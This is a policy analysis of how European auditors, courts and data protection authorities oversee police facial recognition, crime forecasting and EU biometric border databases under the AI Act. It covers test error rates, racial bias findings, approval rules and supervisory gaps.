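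An auditor's access to information mattered more than whether it was local, national or independent of the state. The most detailed reports came from inspectors in Chicago and Los Angeles, who worked for the same cities as the police. Chicago's inspectors were able to disprove what senior staff had told them by checking it against documents and with other agencies. Journalists and campaigners were freer to choose their subject, but they depended on a leak, public records or the goodwill of one police department. Independence from the police did help in one respect, because a force that commissions its own evaluation can replace the model before the results arrive, as Chicago's did.

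It also mattered who required the police to respond. In Los Angeles, the board that ordered the review also set the department's policy. In the Netherlands, members of parliament asked questions for years after the audit, and the ministers' answers are now the best public record of why CAS existed and why it ended. In Germany, the Constitutional Court could bind the states, but challenging each new police law requires a new complaint.

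No auditor could determine whether a force's daily use of forecasts reduced crime, because the police had not kept reliable records of where officers went and why. The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, so it will not solve this problem for programs like CAS.

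## Police facial recognition: who authorises it and what tests found

A face match is easier to check than a crime forecast, because a tester who works with volunteers knows in advance whether the person in the picture is the person in the database. British testers have measured how often police software is wrong and whose faces it gets wrong most often. The AI Act's accuracy rules do not start until December 2027, so for now the Act mainly controls when police may scan a crowd and who must approve it.

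### What a threshold does

Facial recognition software turns each face into a series of numbers and compares them with the numbers for every face in a database, giving each pair a similarity score. The police choose a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people police are looking for. No threshold eliminates both errors, because two pictures of the same man in bad light can score lower than pictures of two brothers.

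The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match. A live system compares passers-by with a list of wanted or missing people, known as a watchlist, and the rate gives the number of false alarms to expect:

expected false matches = people scanned who are not on the list × false positive identification rate

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the facial recognition software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) gives the aim as finding out how the algorithms perform in real police settings. In the test of the live system, about 400 volunteers walked past police cameras among the public. With a threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000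 faces, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the list. It wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 people who were not on it.

Suppose police use those settings to scan 60,000 people outside a stadium, one of whom is on the list. They would get about ten false matches (59,999 × 1/6,000). They would have about a 90% chance of matching the wanted person, because the software misses about one in ten. The ratio of false to correct matches depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd.

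| People in the crowd who are on the list | Expected correct matches | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows. If police are looking for very few people, such as one kidnapped child or one terrorist, most alerts will be wrong even when the error rate seems tiny. An officer who checks each alert before stopping anyone can catch many of the mistakes, but only if they treat the alert as a weak hint.

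The number of false matches depends as much on the length of the list as on the size of the crowd. The NPL found that a list of 1,000 faces cut the false positive rate to one in 60,000, because the software compares each passer-by with a tenth as many people. The police at the stadium could then expect one false match instead of ten. Whoever approves a live search can therefore reduce false matches by insisting on a short list.

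### Whom the software gets wrong

At a threshold of 0.6, the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches rose, and significantly more of them involved Black people than Asian or white people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. A force could therefore introduce a racial disparity by lowering the threshold by 0.02.

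A later NPL test examined retrospective searches of the Police National Database, in which police compare a picture from a security camera, phone or social media account with more than 19 million custody photographs. Police run about 25,000 such searches a month. The algorithm tested came from the company Cognitec. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive rates, and the last column below applies them to 1,000 searches.

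| Person in the picture | False positive identification rate | False results in 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
| Black man | 0.4% | 4 |
| Black woman | 9.9% | 99 |

The testers measured these rates at a low threshold, and a false match does not automatically lead to an arrest, because officers compare the possible matches with the picture. Many of the people police search for are also in the database. But among people who have never been in custody, a search of a Black woman's picture is about 250 times as likely as a search of a white person's to return somebody else, who may then have to explain where they were.

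Police had known about the bias and had a way to reduce it. In 2024 police chiefs raised the threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer suspects, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey describe this as successful lobbying for a system that police knew to be biased. The forces had a point, since a higher threshold also removes correct matches, but to judge the trade-off they needed to count how many of the extra leads were correct.

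The Home Office, the interior ministry, has since bought a different algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias. It also asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how police use the technology, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The NPL later tested other products for police, including a live system from Corsight.

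None of these tests covered police in an EU country. An EU authority that wanted similar figures would have to commission its own tests or rely on the company's figures until the AI Act's accuracy rules take effect.

### Live identification under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. It bans only the use, so a company may sell such a system and a force may buy one. The text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version allows three exceptions, each only as far as strictly necessary:

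- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes that Annex II lists, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years

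Shoplifting and unlawful protest are not on the list. Articles 5(2) to 5(7) set out what has to happen if, for example, police believe a kidnapper is taking a child through a main station and want to switch on live recognition.

1. The country must already have a law that permits live identification and lays down how police request approval and who supervises them. The government must notify the Commission of these rules within 30 days of adopting them. It may make them stricter than the Act.
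2. The force must have assessed the system's impact on fundamental rights and registered it in the EU database. In an emergency the registration can follow later, but the assessment cannot.
3. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve the use in advance. The approval has to rest on objective evidence or clear indications, and it must limit the time, the place and the people covered. In an emergency police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete everything.
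4. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on anyone from the software's output alone.
5. The force must notify both the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use.
6. Both authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes annual reports based on the combined figures.

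The notification duty is the most useful of these for supervision because the supervisor no longer has to discover the system for itself. But the Act sets no deadline for the notification, and police leave out sensitive operational data, so a supervisor might learn that a search took place without learning enough to question it.

The Act also does not define what counts as a single "use". It requires a search to be limited in time and place, and an approval for one afternoon at one station clearly meets that rule. Permanent cameras, like those in Frankfurt, fit it less easily, because a judge who renews the same approval month after month has in effect approved a standing system. The Act also limits each use to what is strictly necessary, which gives the people suing over those cameras a good argument, although the court may accept that the threats there are lasting.

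### The looser rules for recorded footage

If police run the same software on yesterday's recordings, the ban does not apply. Retrospective identification is high-risk instead, and Article 26(10) governs it.

| | Live | Retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed, with high-risk duties |
| Who approves | A judge or an independent administrative authority | A judge or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review |
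| When | Before use; in an emergency, police must ask within 24 hours | Before use or within 48 hours |
| Cases without approval | None | First identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence |
| What supervisors receive | Notification of each use | Yearly reports from police, and case records on request |
| Start date | February 2025 | December 2027, or August 2030 for many older systems |

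The exemption from approval covers the most common search, a first identification, such as when a detective has a picture of an unknown burglar and wants a name. Police need approval when they already have a suspect or a convicted person and want to search footage for them. The Act still forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, and police must record each search in the police file.

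There are reasons to have looser approval rules for searching recordings than for live scanning. Police can take time to check a result, and a search for one burglar does not scan a whole crowd as it walks by. But looser rules are hard to defend for large collections of footage, because a camera network that stores everything lets police reconstruct later who attended a meeting or visited a clinic, which can reveal more than a live alert.

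It also gives police a reason to argue that their system is not live. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes limited short delays, to stop forces from escaping the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not specify how long those delays can be. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place where they were recorded.

### What governments have chosen

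If a government passes no law on live identification, the ban applies there in full. For the 2024 Olympics, France passed a special law that let software look for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags but excluded facial recognition.

The Italian government sent parliament a draft decree on police AI on 24 June 2026 (Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026)), and critics asked for its article on live identification to be deleted. The parties in the governing coalition also disagreed. Ministers approved a changed version on 4 August, after what Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) describes as a warning from the EU.

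The final version keeps the basic scheme but adds safeguards, listed in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie* (Vinciguerra, 2026). Prosecutors and judges both check requests, and the data protection authority has a stronger role. Police may keep video from squares, stadiums and marches but must delete it after seven days. They may analyse faces in it only after someone has committed a crime, and only to confirm the identity of someone who is already a suspect.

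Italy is stricter than the AI Act on searches for an unknown suspect's name. The Act exempts these searches from approval, while the Italian decree does not allow police to search large image archives for a suspect at all. McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that Italy had switched on live recognition by 1 October. The first annual reports should include the number of approvals and refusals, which will show more about the safeguards than the decree does.

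#### Hungary and the banned marches

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that breached the country's "child protection" law, which restricted the portrayal of homosexuality. In practice, this banned Pride marches. Police could already use facial recognition for crimes and for petty offences punishable by detention. The same act let them use it for every petty offence from 15 April, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026). Taking part in a banned march became one of these offences, which also included jaywalking.

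Under the same act, an appeal did not suspend the fine, and the tax authority collected it after 30 days. A person whom the software mistook for a marcher could therefore have had to pay before a court looked at the match.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier soon told Euractiv that the Commission would not hesitate to act, heise's *Pride parades* reports. But Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that the Commission also said the plan's legality under the AI Act depended on whether police would use live or retrospective recognition.

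Liberties, a European network of civil liberties groups, argued that the system counted as live under the AI Act. It can process newly taken pictures and compare them automatically through a direct connection to the national forensic institute. If Liberties is right, the use was unlawful, because petty offences fall under none of the Act's three exceptions. The counter-argument is that the connection does not prove police used the system live. If they photographed a march and searched the pictures a week later, that was retrospective identification, and the Act's rules for that had not yet taken effect. The Law Enforcement Directive's strict necessity requirement did apply, and it would have been a simpler ground for objection, because fining someone for attending a march is a weak reason to process anyone's biometric data.

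Neither law had a promising enforcer in Hungary. A government minister was in charge of the AI Act, and the data protection authority would have had to confront the government over one of its main policies. The remaining option was the European Commission, which can take a member state to court. On 30 September 2025, before the Pride march in Pécs, three organisations asked it to open proceedings (ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025)). Observers had by then seen facial recognition vans at Budapest Pride, and they saw them again in Pécs. A year after the law passed, according to ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, nobody had successfully challenged the use of the technology.

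More than 200,000 people marched in Budapest in 2025, and police did not intervene. On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that the child protection law breached EU law, and in May a new government took office. The 2026 march took place without restrictions. On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the disputed content rules (Robson (2026), in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*), but the face-matching rule is in a separate 2015 act. In June the Helsinki Committee and other groups had asked parliament to restore that act's earlier wording and then consult the public on which offences, if any, justify the technology.

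The EU seems to have the most influence over a national surveillance law before it passes. Brussels put pressure on Italy while ministers were still writing the rules. Hungary passed its law within a day, leaving the Commission only the option of a court case, which can take years.

### When supervisors stepped in, and how they knew

National bodies have several times stopped or punished unlawful police facial recognition, using ordinary powers under laws older than the AI Act. Whether they could use those powers depended on how they learned of each system.

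#### The ministry asked first

Italy's interior ministry planned a live facial recognition system called SARI Real Time, which would compare faces in front of a group of cameras with a watchlist of up to 10,000 people. The ministry submitted the plan to the data protection authority, which gave a negative opinion in spring 2021. The authority found that no Italian law provided for such processing and that the system would have scanned everyone present, including people at political demonstrations, to find a few. The ministry did not put the system into service.

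This is how the directive's duty to consult is supposed to work. The authority did not need to test the software, because the missing legal basis was enough to decide the case, and it did not need to undo anything. But an objection based on a missing law has a limit, because a government can answer it by passing one. Italy did so five years later, with safeguards that the 2021 plan had lacked.

#### A man saw the van

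Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, came across South Wales Police's live facial recognition van while shopping in December 2017 and again at a protest in March 2018. The force had announced its trial and marked its vehicles, so he knew the technology was in use and could challenge it. He sued with the campaign group Liberty, lost in 2019, and won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

The Court found three faults. The rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. As a result, the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient. The force had also never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as British equality law requires. The judges found it understandable that the manufacturer had kept its training data secret, but held that the police still had a duty to check for bias.

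The Court did not ban live recognition, and it accepted that the two scans of Bridges had been proportionate because the intrusion on him was slight. The third finding has probably had the most lasting effect, because after it a force could no longer rely on the software maker's assurances. The NPL tested the same force's software within three years of the judgment.

A court could decide this only because the cameras were in plain view. Austrian climate protesters also knew that police had pictures of them, because officers had stopped and photographed them. Kurier's *Gesichtserkennung bei Klimademo war rechtswidrig* (2026) reports that the later comparison of those pictures with a database was unlawful. People whom police find in old footage usually don't know that the footage exists.

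#### Journalists found it

Clearview AI is an American company that has copied billions of face pictures from the internet and lets customers search them. In early 2020 journalists reported that police in several countries were using it. Sweden's data protection authority opened an investigation, and the police admitted that some employees had used the service without their superiors' approval. In February 2021 the authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000. It also ordered them to train their staff and, where secrecy rules allowed, to tell the people whose pictures they had sent to the company.

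The force's management had apparently not authorised the searches, so no impact assessment or consultation could have alerted the authority. The fine punished a failure to supervise staff, which an order to stop would not have done. The AI Act now bans systems that build face databases by indiscriminate scraping, but it is less clear whether the ban covers an officer who only searches such a database.

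French police had used video-analysis software from the Israeli company BriefCam since 2015. The software sorts recordings by features such as clothing or vehicle type, and some versions can also match faces. The investigative outlet Disclose revealed the police's use of it in November 2023, and the data protection authority, CNIL, then inspected the interior ministry and several towns. In December 2024 the CNIL accepted that police could use such software in criminal investigations, but found that the ministry had skipped the required compliance steps, including an impact assessment. It told the ministry to disable or properly restrict the face-matching function. It also gave formal notice to six towns over their use of the software.

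Inspectors found only one confirmed use of face matching, which suggests that the feared mass use had not happened. But CNIL learned of the software only from a news report, after police had run it for eight years, because the paperwork it should have learned this from was missing. In Czechia, a digital rights group revealed in July 2023 that police were matching faces against the photographs from all Czech identity cards and passports, as Trojánek (2026) recalls in *Kamer analyzujících obličeje v Česku přibývá*. They had been doing so for almost a year.

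#### Nobody told the regulator

The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias in the national police database about a week before it commented on 5 December 2025. By then, more than a year had passed since police chiefs raised the threshold because of the bias and then lowered it again. Deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called the delay "disappointing", since her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)).

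The ICO knew that the database existed and how police used it, and it had the legal power to demand test results, but it had no reason to ask for them. A supervisor could avoid this problem by requiring every force to report its threshold, any change to it and the results of any accuracy test, whether or not anyone has complained.

The AI Act would help supervisors most with live facial recognition, because police must notify them of live searches. But supervisors already find these systems easily, since the cameras stand in public and attract lawsuits. The Swedish, French, Czech and British police were all searching stored pictures, out of public view. For searches of stored pictures, supervisors will depend on yearly reports that start no earlier than December 2027, and Article 26(10) does not expressly require police to include error rates.

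## Biometric border databases: shared systems, divided supervisors

A police force that searches its own photographs answers to its own country's supervisors. At the EU's external borders, however, one country may enter a record that an EU agency stores and another country acts on. Each has a different supervisor, so a traveller harmed by a mistake must find out who made it before anyone can correct it.

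### The systems in December 2026

The EU agency eu-LISA runs the shared databases for borders, visas, asylum and policing. The participating countries enter most of the data and consult it.

| System | What it holds | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Schengen Information System (SIS) | Alerts on wanted or missing people, people to be refused entry, and stolen objects | Running since 1995, upgraded in March 2023 |
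| Visa Information System (VIS) | Visa applications, with photographs and fingerprints | Running |
| Eurodac | Fingerprints and other data on asylum seekers and irregular migrants | Running since 2003, with a wider role since June 2026 |
| Entry/Exit System (EES) | Border crossings and refusals of short-stay visitors from outside the EU, with biometric data | Launched in October 2025, still incomplete |
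| European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) | Applications from visitors who do not need a visa | No launch date |
| Shared biometric matching service | Numerical templates of fingerprints and faces | Serving the VIS and the EES since 2025 |

The EES was due to be fully operational by 10 April 2026, according to eucrim's *Gradual Roll-out of Entry/Exit System Started*. By 9 April it had recorded 45 million crossings and 24,000 refusals of entry, Agence Europe reported, but some countries had technical problems. The Commission therefore let border guards suspend part of the biometric collection when queues grew too long. That grace period ended on 6 September, according to Corry (2026), in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*. Nine countries then got more time, with no fixed end date. Officials allowed this informally after insisting there would be no extension,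 as Liang (2026) reports in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*. Supervisors can therefore no longer rely on the official timetable to know what a border post should be doing.

ETIAS has to wait for the EES. The EU postponed ETIAS indefinitely in August (Euronews, *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again*, 2026), and it still had no launch date in October (Corry, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, 2026).

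The shared matching service lets an officer search several databases with one scan. eu-LISA reports that it went live for the VIS and the EES in 2025. EU law also provides for it to cover the SIS and Eurodac. The Commission's 2019 technical rules for the EES set a false positive identification rate of 0.1%. Software that met this standard could still return about 1,000 wrong matches in a million searches for people who are not in the database.

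### One wrong record in four pairs of hands

Suppose a Brazilian nurse once studied in country A, which took her fingerprints for a residence permit. Country A later deports another woman and enters an alert in the SIS so that border guards will refuse that woman entry. An official mistakenly attaches the nurse's fingerprints to the alert.

Years later the nurse flies to country B to visit her sister. A border guard scans her fingers, and the system correctly reports a match, because the fingerprints in the alert are hers. But the name in the alert is not hers. The guard should notice the mismatch and have B's national SIS office contact its counterpart in A. If the queue is long, the guard may trust the match and send her home.

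Alternatively, A may have attached the right woman's fingerprints, but smudged ones that the software confused with the nurse's. The nurse cannot tell which happened, so she cannot tell whose mistake it was.

| Step | Who is responsible | Supervisor | What the supervisor cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the alert | Country A's authorities | A's data protection authority | Check how B's guard treated the match |
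| Central storage and matching | eu-LISA | EDPS | Correct A's alert |
| Checking the match at the border | Country B's border guards | B's data protection authority | Order A to correct the alert |
| Refusing entry | Country B's border guards | B's courts, on appeal | Let her in while the appeal runs, as a rule |

### Where her complaint can stall

The guard must give the nurse a written refusal with a reason and tell her how to appeal. A court in country B can consider whether the guard should have noticed the wrong name. But country A entered the alert, and under the SIS rules only the country that entered an alert may change or delete it.

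The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in two 2020 visa cases (C-225/19 and C-226/19). The Netherlands had refused one applicant a visa because Hungary objected, and another because Germany objected. The Court ruled that the Dutch authorities had to tell the applicants which country had objected and on what ground. Dutch courts could not examine whether the objection was justified, so the applicants had to challenge it in the country that made it.

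The SIS rules give the nurse more options. She can ask any participating country for access to her data or for a correction. She can also sue in any of them, and the others must enforce the final judgment, so a court in B could decide what happens to A's alert. But she would still need to find and pay a lawyer in a country that has just turned her away.

If she asks B's authorities instead, they must let A state its position before they tell her anything about the alert. If they find evidence of a mistake, they must inform A within two working days. If the two countries still disagree after two months, B must refer the dispute to the data protection authorities concerned and the EDPS. These bodies are supposed to decide together, but the regulation gives none of them a casting vote.

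Writing to the agency that stores the data would not help her. eu-LISA's *Data Protection Office Annual Work Report 2025* (2026) records that its data protection officer dealt with 39 requests from individuals in 2025. Many were inadmissible because people wanted to access or delete data in systems such as the SIS, the VIS or Eurodac. The agency is legally correct, since the countries control that data, but the requests suggest that people do not know whom to contact.

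Nobody has reliable figures on how often such records are wrong. Romania's national SIS office received 3,825 access requests between March and December 2023, while the Romanian data protection authority received 76 in the whole year. The Croatian data protection authority told its European colleagues in 2024 that Croatia had counted 409 requests of all kinds in 2023 but had no structured statistics. Most people who ask for their data are not reporting an error, and some may only want to know whether an alert exists. But if people seldom go on to the data protection authority, it has few complaints in which to spot a pattern.

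### What the auditors found

#### Records that countries did not keep in order

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, examined border information systems in Special Report 20/2019. Its auditors visited Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland and surveyed border guards. They found that guards relied increasingly on the systems but countries entered some data late or incompletely. More than half of the guards who answered the survey had at some time let people cross without consulting the databases.

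eu-LISA's automatic checks of the SIS produced about 3 million quality warnings a month, in a database of some 80 million records. A warning marks a possible fault rather than a proven one, and most SIS records concern objects such as stolen documents. But eu-LISA could only pass the warnings on, because the countries own the records. The auditors also found that some countries sent fingerprints to Eurodac late, which can lead the system to point to the wrong country as responsible for an asylum claim. In 2021 the Court of Auditors again found gaps in how countries and Frontex exchanged border information, though that audit concerned Frontex's work rather than the accuracy of the databases.

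#### Weak security at the centre

The EDPS has inspected eu-LISA repeatedly in recent years. eu-LISA's data protection report shows how far the agency has got with the recommendations.

| Inspection | Subject | Recommendations | Progress by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Eurodac, SIS and VIS | 37 | EDPS had closed 33 |
| December 2023 | Security, records and data retention in the SIS | 22 | EDPS had closed 14 |
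| December 2024 | Security, logs and data retention in the VIS | 44 | eu-LISA had submitted evidence on 12 |
| December 2025 | Data storage, erasure, security and breach reporting in Eurodac | None yet | Inspection just completed |

The published summary of the SIS inspection, the EDPS's *Audit Report on Large-Scale IT System Concerned* (2025), praised eu-LISA's cooperation and told it to report progress every three months, but did not describe any weaknesses. In July 2025 journalists obtained a confidential EDPS report from 2024, apparently on the same inspection. It identified thousands of security flaws of "high" severity and an excessive number of accounts with administrator access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Border Software Vulnerable to Hacks, Confidential Reports Warn* (2025). Biometric Update's *Sopra Steria under fire for EU border biometric system vulnerabilities* reports that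 the contractor, Sopra Steria, had taken between eight months and five and a half years to fix problems.

The Commission replied that no one has found evidence that intruders took any data (Agence Europe, *Security flaws in Schengen Information System*, 2025). Keeping the details secret was reasonable while the flaws were unfixed, because a list would have helped attackers. According to Agence Europe, the audit also found that the agency had not informed its own management board. That is harder to excuse, because the participating countries sit on the board and their data was at risk.

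The inspection changed how eu-LISA works. Following an EDPS recommendation, its data protection officer now takes part in the meetings that decide whether a new system is ready to start. Since September 2025 the officer has also had to report every quarter to the board's audit committee on unfinished EDPS recommendations. Progress remains slow. The SIS report set deadlines of at most 12 months, the last in September 2025, but eight recommendations were still open that December, and the EDPS had extended some deadlines. eu-LISA advertises that it has implemented 98% of audit recommendations, a figure that also covers other auditors. For the EDPS's 2022 and 2023 inspections, the share was about 80%.

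These inspections concentrated on security, logs and deletion, but a secure record can still be wrong. The subjects the EDPS lists for the SIS, VIS and Eurodac inspections since 2023 do not include a test of how often the software confuses two people. In December 2025 eu-LISA, which operates Eurodac, gave supervisors figures on false matches in the system, but these are a weaker check than a test by the supervisors themselves.

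#### Checks inside the countries

National data protection authorities must audit their own country's part of the SIS at least every four years. They have also examined particular kinds of alert together. In 2019 they learned of a rise in alerts that ask police to watch someone without the person's knowledge. They planned a questionnaire and on-site checks, but the pandemic interrupted the inspections for almost two years. Their joint report, with recommendations on documentation, data quality and time limits, appeared in October 2024. An alert entered wrongly when the work began could have affected someone for five years before the report appeared, although each authority could act on any fault as soon as it found it.

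Schengen evaluations add an outside check, in which Commission officials and experts from other countries visit each country in turn and examine its borders, use of the SIS and data protection. Austria, Slovenia and Switzerland were due for evaluation in 2025, according to the Coordinated Supervision Committee (2025). The Court of Auditors considered the evaluations thorough but found that countries were slow to correct faults.

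Even serious findings may have few consequences, as Britain's case shows. In 2018, the news site EUobserver reported that evaluators had found the UK had made unlawful copies of SIS data. Britain kept its access until Brexit ended it at the end of 2020.

### What the Coordinated Supervision Committee can decide

The authorities that supervise these systems meet in the Coordinated Supervision Committee, which consists of the EDPS and the data protection authorities of the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The committee's *Report of Activities 2022-2024* (2025) lists its tasks as exchanging information, helping with inspections, examining unclear rules, studying obstacles to supervision and people's rights, proposing common solutions and raising awareness. The committee began coordinating the supervision of Eurodac in June 2026, according to the EDPB's *Coordinated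 Supervision Committee extends scope to include Eurodac* (2026).

The committee can adopt guides, recommendations, reports and letters, but it cannot order a country to delete an alert or eu-LISA to change its software. Its members keep those powers, each for its own part of the system. In the nurse's case, the committee could put the authorities of A and B in touch and help them agree on what the law requires, but someone in A would still have to issue the order.

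Supervisors of these databases can exchange information more freely than intelligence overseers, whose secrecy rules keep them from comparing cases across borders. The EDPS shares its inspection findings with national authorities, which can use them to decide what to check at home. National authorities can also tell the EDPS how officers use the central system in practice.

The Coordinated Supervision Committee's weakness is the time it takes to agree. The SIS rules require an audit every four years, and similar rules apply to the VIS, the EES and ETIAS, but the authorities were unsure how to calculate the period. The committee began work on the question in 2023 and adopted recommendations in September 2025 (Coordinated Supervision Committee, 2025).

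The EES started before the authorities had agreed on advice for travellers. In December 2025, members of the Coordinated Supervision Committee reported possible failures to tell travellers what the system does with their data, according to its minutes (Coordinated Supervision Committee, 2026). In April 2026, when the system was due to be complete, some members reported a lack of safeguards for people's rights. The guide to requesting one's data was still a draft, and members were still discussing how to handle requests that reach a country other than the one responsible (Coordinated Supervision Committee, 2026). The minutes do not name the countries with problems, so the public cannot press them to act.

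More powers alone would not solve this, because the authorities also lack the staff, money and technical resources to supervise so many systems. But a committee that could settle disputes would help people like the nurse. The European Data Protection Board can already make binding decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation when national authorities disagree about a company that operates across borders. Lawmakers could give it a similar role for disputed border records and leave inspections to national authorities.

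### How ETIAS will screen travellers

ETIAS will look for risks before a traveller leaves home. Its 2018 regulation sets out the steps.

1. A visitor who does not need a visa applies online and gives details such as nationality, home city, education and occupation.
2. The system compares the application with the EU's databases, Europol and Interpol data and a watchlist. It also applies screening rules.
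3. If it finds nothing, it grants the authorisation automatically.
4. If it finds a possible match, a central unit at Frontex checks whether the match concerns the applicant.
5. If the match stands or doubts remain, officials in one responsible country examine the application and decide.

The screening rules compare applicants with "risk indicators", which combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The Commission defines the risks, partly from statistics on groups with unusually high rates of overstaying or refusal. Frontex's central unit then sets the indicators. The indicators may not be based on age or sex alone, and may not use information that reveals traits such as race, religion or political opinions.

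A young man could therefore draw attention because other people of his age, nationality and occupation overstayed. Nationality and home city can also stand in for ethnic origin, even though the regulation forbids indicators based on ethnic origin. As a safeguard, EU rules bar officials from refusing anyone because of a risk indicator alone and require them to assess each person individually. Whether officials judge independently will need testing in practice, since they may defer to the system's warnings. Spanish police, for example, seldom departed from automatic risk levels in domestic violence cases.

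A refused applicant must appeal in the country that made the decision, under that country's law. Responsibility for the data is less clear. In April 2026 the supervisors were still discussing whether Frontex and the national units are joint controllers, who decide together how to use the data, or controllers one after the other. Under EU data protection law, an applicant can generally turn to any joint controller. If responsibility passes from one controller to the next, the applicant has to know at which step the mistake happened.

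#### A rights board that advises

An independent ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board will review how the screening affects people. Its members come from Frontex's fundamental rights office and its consultative forum, the EDPS, the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The Guidance Board advises the screening board, whose members represent the countries, Frontex and Europol, but it cannot veto a risk indicator.

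The Coordinated Supervision Committee's December 2025 minutes show that the board has already raised several problems, including the handling of applicants' requests, the impact assessment and the use of AI. The committee had earlier written to the Commission about unresolved data protection issues, warning that they would become harder to fix as technical work advanced. The delay to ETIAS gives the Commission and the countries time to deal with these issues.

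### The Court's limit on self-learning profiles

The Court of Justice set limits on similar screening in case C-817/19, decided on 21 June 2022. The Ligue des droits humains had challenged the Belgian law implementing the Passenger Name Record Directive, under which airlines send booking data to national police units. The units compare this data with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" that describe suspicious patterns.

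The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Because the criteria must be set in advance, police may not use self-learning AI that changes the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court added that it may be impossible to understand why an opaque program flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy. It also had evidence that in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people whom the automated processing flagged turned out to be false matches when officers checked.

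Officials must therefore review each match individually, and the criteria must take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as those that raise suspicion. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to sue. Police need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure, but a court must be able to examine them.

The judgment does not ban all machine learning. A unit might use it to find patterns in old data, have officials review and finalize the resulting criteria, and then apply them unchanged. The Court's concern about opacity would still apply if the officials could not explain why a criterion predicts anything.

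The judgment does not bind ETIAS directly, because ETIAS has a different legal basis. But the Court relied partly on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also covers ETIAS. Fixed indicators set by Frontex appear to respect the limit on self-learning, but an update that let software rewrite them without human review would breach it. It is harder to say whether applicants can learn enough about an indicator to challenge it, because publishing it would also show people which answers to change.

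### The Dutch visa profiles

The Dutch foreign ministry has profiled travellers with a national algorithm since 2015, sorting applicants for short-stay visas by risk. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC revealed this in April 2023. The profiles used characteristics including nationality, sex and age, and applicants with higher scores faced more intensive checks.

The ministry's data protection officer had advised it in 2022 to stop the profiling to avoid discrimination. The ministry continued, arguing that the score only guided the work and that staff decided each application. That argument is weaker if officials look harder for reasons to refuse one group, because they will probably find more. Feeding those refusals into the next profile would create the same loop as in predictive policing.

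An officer inside the ministry knew of the system and could inspect it and give advice, but could do no more than that. The public learned of the advice from journalists. A short-stay visa from the Netherlands is normally valid throughout the Schengen area, so the profiles influenced who could travel to countries whose supervisors had no power over the tool.

### Until the end of 2030

Under Article 111(1) of the AI Act, AI components of the large EU databases, including the SIS, the VIS, Eurodac, the EES and ETIAS, have until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act if they are on the market or in service before 2 August 2027. That is five months later than the deadline for older police systems. Before the 2030 deadline, only the Act's bans apply to these components.

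eu-LISA's data protection officer reports that several systems already in operation use machine learning. Until the AI Act's compliance deadline, the EDPS can inspect them under data protection law and the databases' own regulations, but it cannot hold them to the Act's rules on accuracy, testing and human oversight.

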